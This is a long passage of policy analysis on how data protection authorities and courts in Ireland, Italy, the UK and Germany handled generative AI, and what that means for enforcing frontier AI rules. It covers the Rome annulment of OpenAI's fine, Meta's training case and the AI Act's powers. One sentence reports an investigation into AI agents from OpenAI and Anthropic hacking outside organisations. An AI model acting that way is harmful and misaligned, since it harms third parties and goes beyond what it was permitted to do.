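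EU and English law are closer than the two rulings suggest, because the courts answered different questions. In *SCHUFA* the authority had decided the merits of the complaint, while in *Delo* it had declined to. Article 57 contains the phrase "to the extent appropriate" in both the EU and UK versions. The systems differ in what a complainant can do after a refusal. An EU court can examine for itself whether the company broke the law, whereas an English court mostly asks whether the Commissioner handled the complaint rationally, and the complainant has to sue the company to get a ruling on the law.

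The ICO answered Open Rights Group's complaint about Meta without ruling on whether Meta needed consent, and after *Delo* that response is hard to overturn. Some of the ICO's freedom to settle matters informally therefore comes from how English judges read articles that are worded almost identically in UK and EU law.

### The Court of Rome and ChatGPT

OpenAI appealed Decision 755 on ten grounds. The Tribunale di Roma examined only the first, that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide, and the outcome depended on the order of events.

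| Date | Event | Who could decide the case, on the court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Any national authority, for its own country |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI creates its Irish subsidiary | Same |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante imposes its ban | Same |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante sends OpenAI formal charges | Same |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the Irish establishment | The DPC, as lead authority |
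| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts Decision 755 | The DPC |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision | The DPC |

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, cross-border cases go to the authority of the company's main or only EU establishment. The GDPR contains no rule for a company that acquires an establishment while another authority is already investigating it. French and Swedish regulators asked the European Data Protection Board about this gap in 2019. The Board answered in *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) that the role of lead authority can pass from one authority to another until there is a final decision. A company that sets up in the EU partway through a case benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the first authority must transfer the file. The court accepted that the Opinion is not binding legislation but treated it as an authoritative guide for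 judges and regulators.

The Garante did not dispute that the DPC had become the lead authority. It defended the division it had made in Decision 755, under which it kept the infringements that had ended before 15 February 2024 and sent the continuing ones to the DPC. It argued that the rules in force when an infringement happened should apply to it, and cited paragraph 16 of the Opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature".

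The judge, Damiana Colla, gave three answers. First, "mainly" does not mean "only". The Board was explaining that a company's establishment is more likely to change during a long infringement than a short one, and it did not exclude completed infringements. Second, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's account, the Garante's distinction would have reversed the usual order of questions, because a court would have to decide what kind of infringement had taken place before it knew which authority had the right to investigate. Third, the principle that acts are governed by the law in force at the time did not help the Garante, because the facts had changed but the law had not.

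The court then found that no exception applied. A national authority keeps a case that affects people only in its own country, may take urgent provisional measures under Article 66, and may act if the lead authority declines the case. The court also noted that the other European authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Dublin.

The court was right about the wording of the Opinion. The Board devoted a separate part of it to companies that arrive from outside the EU, and did not distinguish there between completed and continuing infringements. The Board did write, awkwardly, that competence can switch until a final decision "by the LSA", meaning the lead authority, although a company without an EU establishment has none. The Board's conclusion has the same flaw. But reading the phrase to exclude such companies would leave that part of the Opinion with no effect. The Garante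 had a better argument, that the Board aimed to prevent "forum shopping", in which companies choose a convenient regulator, but the Board's own answer to that danger was to check that the new establishment is genuine.

The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Once it found that the Garante lacked competence, it did not need to decide the other nine grounds. Italian procedure also bars judges from ruling on powers that an authority has not yet exercised, according to PPC Land, and the power now belonged to the DPC. The court divided the costs between the parties because the questions were new. In May 2025, OpenAI had provided a bank guarantee for the full €15 million to suspend the fine during the appeal, and the court declared the guarantee void.

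The statutory text decided this case through a rule on jurisdiction. A foreign company in any other industry would have won on the same ground if it had opened an Irish office during an Italian investigation. Developers get no guidance from the judgment on whether they may train on scraped data, how they must inform people or how they should check ages.

The Garante's choices exposed it to that rule. It took ten months after its ban to send formal charges, and it sent them 20 days before the DPC's recognition. After the recognition, it could have transferred the whole file and raised objections to any Irish draft decision, but it continued alone for almost nine months.

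The judgment also left intact the intervention that changed ChatGPT. OpenAI contested the fine and the publicity campaign in Decision 755, and the court accepted that the Garante had lawfully begun its proceedings. The notices, objection form and age checks of 2023 date from when the Garante was still competent. The Garante lost the power to punish, including for OpenAI's breach of a condition that the Garante itself had set. Any authority that lifts a ban in exchange for promises now has to consider that another regulator may enforce them.

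### What happened to the file

The Garante could have appealed only to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, and does not appear to have done so. imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) reported in September that three Court of Cassation rulings had strengthened the Garante in other disputes. The court also settled a debate by holding that the Italian Privacy Code sets a time limit for the Garante to charge an offender. Charging a company sooner would help the Garante in cases like OpenAI's, because the company would have less time to acquire a lead authority.

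The DPC has held files on OpenAI from several countries since 2024, but it does not appear to have opened a formal inquiry into OpenAI's training. It may be examining the matter privately, or it may see little reason to revisit ChatGPT's 2022 launch now that OpenAI consults it on new products. As far as is publicly known, the Italian charges have been neither proven nor dismissed.

Canada's regulators did reach the merits, finding in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent from the beginning, PPC Land reports. They took three years, so a case can be slow even without the one-stop-shop.

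### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne was the only European court to examine AI training on social-media posts in any depth before Meta began. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia had asked it for an urgent injunction against Meta's plan. Because this was a civil claim, the one-stop-shop did not apply and the court could consider whether the plan was legal, whereas Hamburg's regulator could have imposed only a temporary measure. The court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025, four days before the planned start.

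It worked through the legitimate interests test on a preliminary basis. Meta had a legitimate purpose in training an AI model. No equally effective and less intrusive means was available, because training needs large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full. On the balance, the court gave weight to the following points:

- Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find.
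- It had announced the plan in 2024 and notified users through its apps.
- Users could object, or switch their posts to private.
- The training data would not contain direct identifiers such as users' names, email addresses or postal addresses.

The court acknowledged that the data would include some sensitive data and information about children and other third parties. It held that when someone posts sensitive data about another person, the prohibition in Article 9 takes effect only if that person asks for removal. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, since someone whose illness a relative mentioned on Facebook may never learn that the post exists. But without such a reading, nobody could lawfully train on a large body of public posts, because some sensitive data always gets in.

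The court also rejected a claim that Meta would breach the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, by combining a user's data from different services.

The Cologne ruling is the clearest example so far of a regulator's choices becoming part of the law. The judges relied on Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC had requested, and took into account safeguards that Meta had developed during its talks with the DPC. They also noted that the DPC, which had decided to monitor Meta and take no formal action, shared their view. The DPC had stressed that its decision was not an approval, but the decision still carried weight in court.

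The ruling would therefore not carry over automatically to the UK, even though Article 6(1)(f) has the same wording there. When the ICO announced the changes it had obtained, it did not mention de-identification. The ruling is also limited as a precedent in Germany, because the judges made only the summary assessment that urgent proceedings allow, and a full trial could reach a different result.

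### Amazon and TikTok

Fines outside AI have also fared badly in court. In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising, at that time the largest penalty under the GDPR. A tribunal upheld the fine in March 2025, but it was annulled in 2026. Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, so the fine came from the lead authority. That status would have saved the Garante's fine in Rome, but the Amazon case shows that it does not guarantee a fine will survive in court.

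When the DPC fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, it also ordered the company to suspend transfers of European users' data to China unless it brought them into line with the GDPR. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported on 30 June that the DPC was reconsidering the ban because of a court ruling.

These cases lower the chance that a penalty survives, so in the deterrence calculation set out earlier, the same legal maximum deters companies less. They matter less to a company that cannot wait for a judgment. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023 without first asking a court to suspend the ban, and X gave its undertaking to the Irish High Court two days after the DPC began proceedings there. Both companies gave way when litigation would have harmed them more than complying. A company facing a large fine has a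 strong reason to litigate, because it keeps the money while it appeals.

### Choosing where and when to establish

After the Rome judgment, a foreign AI company that faces several national investigations has a strong reason to set up in the EU before any of them ends, because one recognised establishment moves every unfinished case to a single authority. ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of country, and the speed of recognition, "a strategic lever for risk management". PPC Land argues that the system rewards companies for choosing the country whose authority is the busiest or slowest.

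The case does not prove that OpenAI made such a calculation. It created its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, so the ban cannot have been the reason, and a company with many European customers has ordinary commercial reasons to open an office there. PPC Land observes that OpenAI created the subsidiary four days after the data breach, but the court made no finding about its motives. A company that does the same after this judgment will know about the ruling, so its timing will deserve more suspicion.

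The EDPB has tried to make it harder for companies to gain a single lead authority by opening an EU office. In Opinion 8/2019 it required an establishment to be real and lasting, and told authorities to check. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*, it tightened the test on 13 February 2024, two days before the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish office. An EU headquarters now counts as the main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If the decisions are made in San Francisco, the National Law Review explains, there is no lead authority and each national regulator can act. This test is hard to meet for a company whose researchers and executives are nearly all in the United States. An authority must also share its assessment with the others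 concerned, so the DPC cannot declare itself the lead authority on its own.

The case for a single regulator is still good. Without one, authorities in 30 countries could each have fined OpenAI for the same launch and set their own conditions for the service's return, as Italy did with age checks. The EDPB also argued in 2019 that the authority in the country where a company is established can enforce its decision, because the company has something there to enforce it against. The DeepSeek case has since illustrated this. Other authorities can limit what the lead authority does. In the WhatsApp case of 2021, they objected to the DPC's draft, and the EDPB made it raise the fine, which ended up at €225 million.

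All these advantages depend on the lead authority producing a decision. Other regulators could object in the WhatsApp case because the lead authority had produced a draft. They have had no draft to object to on ChatGPT's launch since they gave up their files. They were promised consistency, but there has so far been no ruling on the launch anywhere in the EU.

DeepSeek could use the same route. If it opened a genuine European headquarters before the Garante finished its investigation, the case would pass to that country's authority, and the Garante could only comment, object or take urgent measures. But DeepSeek would then have to move real decisions about Europeans' data out of China, and it would have European assets from which a regulator could collect fines.

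## Mandates, resources and political pressure

The courts have left data protection authorities considerable choice over when to intervene and which powers to use, so their different choices must partly reflect differences between the authorities themselves. An authority might prefer talks because it is short of staff, because its government wants investment, or because its leaders are close to the companies they supervise. Budgets, official letters and annual reports offer some evidence for each of these explanations. The dates of these documents matter as much as their contents, since a letter written in 2026 cannot explain a decision made in 2024.

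### Staff and money

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) reports that it grew from 196 staff at the start of 2023 to 295 at the start of 2026. The Irish state gave it €29.12 million for 2025, about €1 million more than in 2024, although it added 44 people during the year. It asked for €39.8 million for 2026, an increase of more than a third. According to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025), it wanted to combat an "unfair narrative" that it was soft on Big Tech. Most of the requested increase, €8 million, was for pay.

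The ICO has far more to spend, as the ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) shows.

| | DPC, 2025 | ICO, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | €29.12 million | £111.9 million |
| Pay | €19.36 million | £79.6 million |
| Main source | The Irish state | Data protection fees, £98.0 million |
| Income kept from fines | None | £4.4 million |

The ICO's pay bill is more than four times the DPC's, but the ICO also enforces freedom of information law and serves a much larger population, while the DPC's technology work covers the whole EU. In 2025 the DPC recorded 498 engagements in its multinational technology category, of which 352 were directly with technology companies. Its 57% figure is the share of those 352 that the DPC started, which was 200.

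According to Des Hogan, chairperson of the Data Protection Commission, the workload is also rising because many people now use AI to make their complaints, which adds to the volume and complexity of the paperwork (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

The Garante's output is a better guide to its capacity than its funding, because the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's finance police, helps with its inspections. ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026) lists 807 board decisions, 506 corrective and sanctioning measures and 130 inspections in 2025. Many of these concerned domestic matters such as telemarketing, so the totals are not directly comparable with the four large inquiries the DPC finished that year. Fines collected are easier to compare. The Garante took in more than €37 million in one year, while the DPC had collected barely €20 million in more than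 eight.

A shortage of staff does not seem to explain why authorities chose talks. The DPC went to court against X in August 2024, but in 2025, when it had more staff, it dealt with LinkedIn and ChatGPT Agent through recommendations. The ICO is much richer than the Garante but has taken fewer formal steps on generative AI. An urgent order also takes few resources, and the Garante issued the one against ChatGPT within ten days of the data breach.

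Resources probably matter more once a case is open. The Garante needed ten months to send OpenAI formal charges, and the DPC's inquiry into Grok's training has been open since April 2025. A company that contests a case can also tie up a regulator's small legal team, and the DPC reported a rise in litigation by companies in 2025.

### What governments ask for

The British government has been much more explicit than the GDPR that data protection should serve growth. Ministers wrote to the ICO about growth on 24 December 2024, and the ICO (2025) replied on 16 January with five initiatives. A year later the ICO (2026) reported its progress to the Prime Minister. It said the Data (Use and Access) Act had strengthened its role in promoting innovation and competition, and estimated that the ICO had generated about £233 million of value for UK businesses over five years. It also said its planned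 AI code would make the UK the "destination of choice" for developers who want to test ideas before entering the European market.

That last aim is unusual for a data protection authority, because it treats the order in which companies launch their products as a measure of success. The ICO's choices also still depend on the statutory text. One of the five initiatives would let firms test new ideas under a temporary exemption from specific requirements. As Slaughter and May pointed out, data protection law does not currently allow this kind of real-world testing, so Parliament would have to change it.

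On 28 January 2026, the technology and business secretaries wrote to regulators asking for a plan by May (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). The ministers wanted guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that could handle products that change after approval, and sandboxes where legal uncertainty held companies back. Regulators must also report every year on how their approach has enabled AI-driven innovation and growth.

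Ministers sent the letter to 19 regulators, not only the ICO, according to the UK government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*. They did not ask any regulator to drop a case or spare a company, and they wrote that adoption depends on people's confidence that AI is safe. However, the letter requires each regulator to describe the growth it enabled but not the harm it prevented.

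The ICO (2026) summarised its reply on 29 May, promising work on the AI code, guidance on agents, and help for consumers with increasingly personalised AI. Wiggin's *ICO outlines its role in enabling AI-powered innovation* lists three areas of focus, including transparency and control for the public. The reply therefore kept the ICO's protective work. The improvements the ICO sought from ten AI developers became public that October.

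Neither the letters nor the Act's new objectives can have caused the short British pause in Meta's training plan. Meta announced its return on 13 September 2024, more than three months before the first letter and almost a year before the objectives took effect. The ICO may already have favoured growth by then. In January 2025 it called its commitment to growth "continuing", and lawyers had read the Snap decision of May 2024 as a promise kept to innovators. The letters could better explain the launch of Muse, which Meta brought to the UK after them and before the EU, but the 13-day gap is too short to prove much.

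Regulators elsewhere use similar language without a ministerial letter. The DPC says innovation and regulation "must co-exist", and its strategy includes supporting organisations. The Garante gives more weight to the person. Its *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) describes its mission as protecting human beings and their dignity. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority* describes the Garante's legal role in nearly the same terms.

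### How the authorities describe their methods

The DPC says it directs its resources where they bring the greatest benefit to the most people. It prefers to engage with companies early, and acts only when that engagement suggests a company is breaking the law or is likely to. This explains its treatment of LinkedIn and OpenAI, and the months of talks it held with X before going to court.

The *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer's foreword* (2026) to the ICO's last annual report calls the ICO "a regulator that enables as well as enforces" and says its enforcement pipeline has become "more focused". Critics could read "more focused" as a polite way of saying that the ICO is doing less.

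The Garante gives its urgent orders more prominence, opening its summary of the year (Garante Privacy, 2026) with the order against DeepSeek. ADVANT Nctm describes the Garante's approach to AI as more than enforcement, because the regulator also tries to address risks early and has advised on guidelines for AI in schools.

These descriptions are weak evidence of why regulators acted, because regulators write them after the event, and an authority that has just issued a ban will naturally say that it believes in acting quickly. A stated method explains a decision only if someone could have used it to predict the decision beforehand. The Italian record meets this standard, because the Garante had issued an urgent order against Replika in February 2023, the month before it acted against ChatGPT. The Irish record meets it only partly. In April 2023 Helen Dixon warned against rushing into bans,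 yet 16 months later the DPC asked a judge to stop X. Dixon had left by then, so either the change of leadership or X's behaviour could explain the difference.

### Disputes over independence

All three authorities have faced questions about their leadership since 2025. The complaints are quite different, and only the Irish one is directly about closeness to an AI developer.

In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney became Ireland's third data protection commissioner, completing the DPC's change from one commissioner to three. Campaigners objected because she had worked as a lobbyist for Meta, and the DPC is Meta's lead authority. The counterargument is that regulators need people who know how large platforms make decisions, and that Sweeney is one of three commissioners.

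Capture theory gives the objection some support. But the appointment came after the DPC had asked Meta to pause, taken X to court and reviewed Meta's revised training plan, so it cannot explain those decisions. It could affect later ones. The clearest evidence so far is the DPC's December 2026 statement that training on private messages breaks the GDPR, which does not look like the work of a captured authority, although a single statement is weak evidence.

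The Italian dispute is about money and conduct. Prima Pagina News' *Roma* (2026) reported on 15 January that the finance police were searching the Garante's offices and seizing phones and computers. Prosecutors were investigating alleged embezzlement and corruption, and the suspects reportedly included the authority's president. In June, Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026) reported that Italy's Court of Auditors was examining the board's expenses, including taxis and disputed reimbursements. These are allegations, not findings of guilt.

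The board had already refused to step down despite calls for resignations from across the media and politics, according to Civile.it's hostile editorial *The Privacy Crisis in Light of Recent Events in Italy*. There is a serious argument for letting a board finish its term even in a scandal. *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy*, a paper by the Italian privacy group Progetto Winston Smith, argues that governments must not use a reorganisation to cut a board's mandate short. It cites a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice to argue that members should be removable only for good cause and under conditions fixed by law. Otherwise a government that disliked a decision could remove the board by redesigning the authority.

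In the UK, campaigners have accused the ICO of using its formal powers too little, as Open Rights Group did over Meta's training plan. The ICO says it chooses whichever intervention will change behaviour, and its record on fines gives it some support. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) reported £33.8 million in fines for the year, including more than £14 million for Reddit, though £18.3 million was still under appeal. The criticism is fairer about the ICO's work on AI, where it has not fined a developer for training a generative model, than about the regulator as a whole.

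The ICO also lost its Information Commissioner, John Edwards, in 2026. He stepped back on 26 February while an outside investigator examined a workplace matter, and resigned on 19 June after the investigation found a case to answer. According to the ICO (2026), staff continued to make decisions under its normal scheme of delegation. The ministers had asked for an AI plan a month before Edwards stepped back, and the ICO replied during his absence in a letter signed by its chief executive, Paul Arnold.

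The Information Commission was still looking for a permanent chair when it replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 26 November the barrister Karon Monaghan began a review of its culture and governance. DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) states that the review will also cover the Commission's relationship with DCMS, the culture department, which both sponsors the Commission and commissioned the review.

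### Which explanations fit the cases

The table sets each explanation against three decisions that the authorities made before any of these disputes.

| Explanation | Italian order against ChatGPT, 2023 | Irish court action against X, 2024 | Short UK pause for Meta, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of staff and money | Weak: an urgent order is cheap, but other authorities could have afforded one | Against: talks cost less than litigation | Against: the ICO had far more money than the DPC |
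| Pressure for growth | Predicts nothing | Against, if it applied | Fits, but the known letters came later |
| Closeness to the company | Predicts nothing | Against | Possible, with no direct evidence |
| The authority's usual method | Fits: it had just done the same to Replika | Partly: talks came first | Partly: Snap had received a formal notice |
| The company's response to a request | Does not fit: the ban came before any refusal | Fits: X refused to stop | Fits: Meta had already paused |
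| Legal freedom to act alone | Necessary, but other EU authorities had it too | Section 134 supplied the power | Necessary: the ICO could decide without the EU |

Pressure for growth could explain only the British case, and even there the dates don't fit well. Closeness to the company is the weakest explanation, because it would have predicted that the DPC would leave X alone. If the theory also allowed that a captured regulator sometimes makes an example of one unpopular company, it would fit almost any decision and no longer be useful.

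The company's response best explains the outcomes in Ireland and the UK, where both authorities began with requests. It doesn't explain the outcome in Italy, where the Garante imposed a ban before negotiating. The strongest candidate explanation for the Italian order is the authority's own habits. The law gave the Garante the freedom to issue the order, but every other EU authority had the same freedom over OpenAI in March 2023, and none stopped the service.

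Leadership may explain some of the remaining variation. The same Italian board was in office for the orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. But a single leader can use quite different tools. In the UK, the ICO under Edwards threatened Snap with an enforcement notice and settled Meta's plan through talks.

### What the files would show

Public documents cannot settle which of these reasons counted, because authorities explain their decisions to persuade people. Records written before each decision would be much better evidence:

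- **Garante:** the advice its president received before signing the order of 30 March 2023, and any note on whether to consult other authorities first.
- **DPC:** its correspondence with X before August 2024, the legal advice on section 134, and a list of the options it considered, with costs.
- **ICO:** staff advice on Meta between June and September 2024, and any contact with ministers about it. Advice to wait for the EDPB's opinion would be especially revealing, whether the ICO had rejected it or nobody had offered it.
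- **Companies:** Meta's planned launch dates before either regulator intervened, and any internal estimate of how likely each authority was to act.

A list of the options an authority rejected would be more useful than its final reasons, because it would show whether the authority considered a stronger tool and why it didn't use it. For example, if the DPC had decided against taking another company to court because it lacked lawyers, resources would deserve more weight than the public record suggests.

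The reviews now under way are unlikely to supply such records. Monaghan's team will hear from ICO staff about culture and governance. In 2025 the DPC hired the consultancy Indecon to examine its structure and how it works, through staff interviews and workshops. Italian prosecutors have seized phones and computers, but for a criminal case about alleged embezzlement and corruption.

Italy may offer a test that doesn't require access to the regulator's files. The Garante's current board is due to leave in 2027, and its successors will work under nearly the same articles. If they stop using urgent orders against AI companies that have no EU establishment, that would be good evidence that the orders of 2023 and 2025 were due more to the people in charge than to the text.

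## What the record means for frontier AI oversight bodies

The GDPR's drafters did not have chatbots in mind, so the Irish, Italian and British authorities had to apply general powers to a new product. Legislators have since written laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and chosen bodies to enforce them. Like the data protection authorities, these bodies have to decide when to act, which power to use and when to stop. Because the laws are new, legislators can still change how much they leave to the enforcers' discretion.

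### What today's enforcers may decide

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. These providers must assess and reduce that risk, but the Act does not specify how much risk is too much. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the Act's key terms.

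Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, much like the enforcement pyramid. The Office first asks for documents and information. Under Article 92, it can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

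The maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with €400 million under the GDPR. The Commission can fine a company if it shows that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld information, gave misleading answers, refused to comply with a measure under Article 93, or refused access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

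The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for these cases, now lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens a case. It can, for example, keep a model off the market if it finds at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. The rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

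No court has tested this power, and it has two possible weaknesses. First, the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, so a company could argue that a power to ban a model needs a firmer basis than a procedural regulation. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. Second, Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for fines, whereas disobeying an order under the GDPR can lead to its highest fines. The Commission would probably have to fine the company for the underlying infringement instead.

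The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The Office had found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The Office does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model yet.

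Most providers sign a voluntary code to show that they comply. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories promise to write and follow a framework for managing systemic risk. They set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. They also make the "go/no-go" decision on release themselves, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted in its comparison of company policies. Signing does not prove compliance, so the AI Office can still find fault with a signatory.

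California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The state's Attorney General enforces the law but has no power under it to stop a model. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework.

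New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Both state laws face some political uncertainty because President Trump signed an order targeting state AI regulation days before the governor first signed the Act, as the National Law Review noted.

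The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. It tests models and informs ministers, but it has no power to issue orders or fines. In January 2025 the UK government said it would place binding requirements on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful systems and strengthen the Institute's role. No such law appears to have followed. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the Institute into an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

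| | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | None; the AI Security Institute tests and advises |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, including urgent interim measures | No | No; civil penalties | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
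| Left open | What counts as acceptable systemic risk; whether the powers cover models still in testing | What a developer's framework must promise | Details that the office will settle in its rules | Almost everything, since companies cooperate voluntarily |

### A fast power to pause

Companies have responded much faster to losing a product than to the prospect of a fine. OpenAI met the Garante's first conditions 29 days after the order, long before the Garante fined it. X refused the DPC's request, then gave way within two days in the Irish High Court.

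A pause works only on a company that has something to lose in the country. DeepSeek's website remained accessible in Italy after the Garante's order. A pause also doesn't fix a product by itself. Luka's age checks still had defects two years after the order against Replika, and X may have kept the benefit of a model trained on posts it later deleted. The Garante did best when it told the company in detail what would end the ban, as with OpenAI.

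The power should carry over reasonably well to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which sell to businesses throughout the EU, but it carries over badly to a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can say it has shut down the faulty model and now uses a different one. An order that names one model may therefore achieve little. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which measures they could require, such as restricting internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

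The Commission has mentioned its strongest powers in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Threats like this are easy to make, and their credibility will depend on what happens the first time a company defies one. The DPC's warnings probably carried more weight after it had taken X to court.

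Requiring a judge's approval need not slow an urgent order much. The DPC had to persuade a judge and still got its result within two days. This is only one case, and the company was already using the data and had little time to prepare a defence, but it is evidence that a regulator can act quickly while subject to an outside check.

### Review before launch

Regulators have secured their largest changes to AI training before the training started. LinkedIn reduced the data it planned to use and filtered out trade union groups, and Meta added de-identification. In cases that began after launch, X had processed 93 days of posts by the time it stopped, and the ICO spent months obtaining documents from Snap while teenagers were using its chatbot.

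Advance review can also produce very little. After about five months of talks, the published changes to ChatGPT Agent were clearer notices. The reviews relied on the companies' own documents and an occasional demonstration.

A frontier body may have less time than regulators had for those reviews. LinkedIn gave the DPC more than seven months. Under the EU code, a signatory must settle its safety framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code. A report that arrives the day before release could meet that wording.

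The EU does get earlier notice. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The threshold depends partly on the computing power used in training, so a notification may come months before the launch. That gives the AI Office time to ask questions, but the model will be unfinished and the most important test results will not exist yet.

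How long a review should take depends partly on who bears the delay. Meta's 347-day wait in the EU kept a product from European users and cost Meta money, and it is hard to show that the extra eight months or so over the British wait achieved more than filtering and better paperwork. A fixed period of, say, 30 or 60 days would limit these losses, but it would also give developers a reason to say little until the period ended, unless incomplete answers paused it.

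### Reasons, and a status short of approval

The DPC and the ICO both let Meta go ahead without approving its plan or publishing their legal reasoning. Campaigners therefore had nothing to challenge, and competitors had to guess which of Meta's concessions had mattered. The court in Cologne still gave some weight to the DPC's choice to monitor Meta.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem. If a provider offers commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, Article 93 allows the Commission to make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Under its procedural rules, the Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or if the decision rested on misleading information. This is much better than the promises unnamed companies made to the DPC in December 2026, which outsiders cannot check.

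The Commission has to issue a formal decision only if it has opened a case. If it settles everything before that by asking questions and accepting answers, it need not issue one, and the outcome could be as opaque as Irish supervision.

The case for secrecy is stronger in frontier AI oversight than in data protection. A published account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could teach other people to do it. Developers may also volunteer less information if they expect it to be published. CalMatters reports that California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and this concern seems to be part of the reason. An oversight body could keep those details secret and still publish a short notice for each review, listing the model, the dates, what the reviewers tested and did not test, and what the company agreed to change. The notice would also state that the review is not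 an approval and lapses if the model changes substantially. A court or a customer would then know how much weight to give the review.

### One enforcer or several

Having several data protection authorities in the EU helped enforcement in some cases and hindered it in others. In March 2023 any national authority could have stopped ChatGPT, but only the Italian one did. With a single European enforcer that preferred talks, ChatGPT would have stayed online and OpenAI would have had no deadline for its new notices. But the need to win other authorities' support lengthened Meta's wait, and the Rome court annulled the fine on OpenAI because the Italian authority had kept a case that belonged to the Irish one.

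The AI Act avoids the Rome problem for models, because a company that opens an office in Dublin keeps the same enforcer. The European Commission explains that the Act's rules for models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the Commission enforces those rules itself. But member states share the enforcement of the rest of the Act, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model. An AI product usually combines a model with an app and other software, so one fault could concern both the Commission and a national authority, and each might wait for the other to act.

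With a single enforcer, there is also no one to step in if it fails to act. The GDPR partly addresses this problem through its urgency procedure, but under the AI Act nobody outside the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model in the same way. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a risk, and companies that build on a model can complain, but the Office decides how to respond to both. A simple improvement would be to require the Office to answer the panel's alerts publicly, with reasons, within a set number of weeks.

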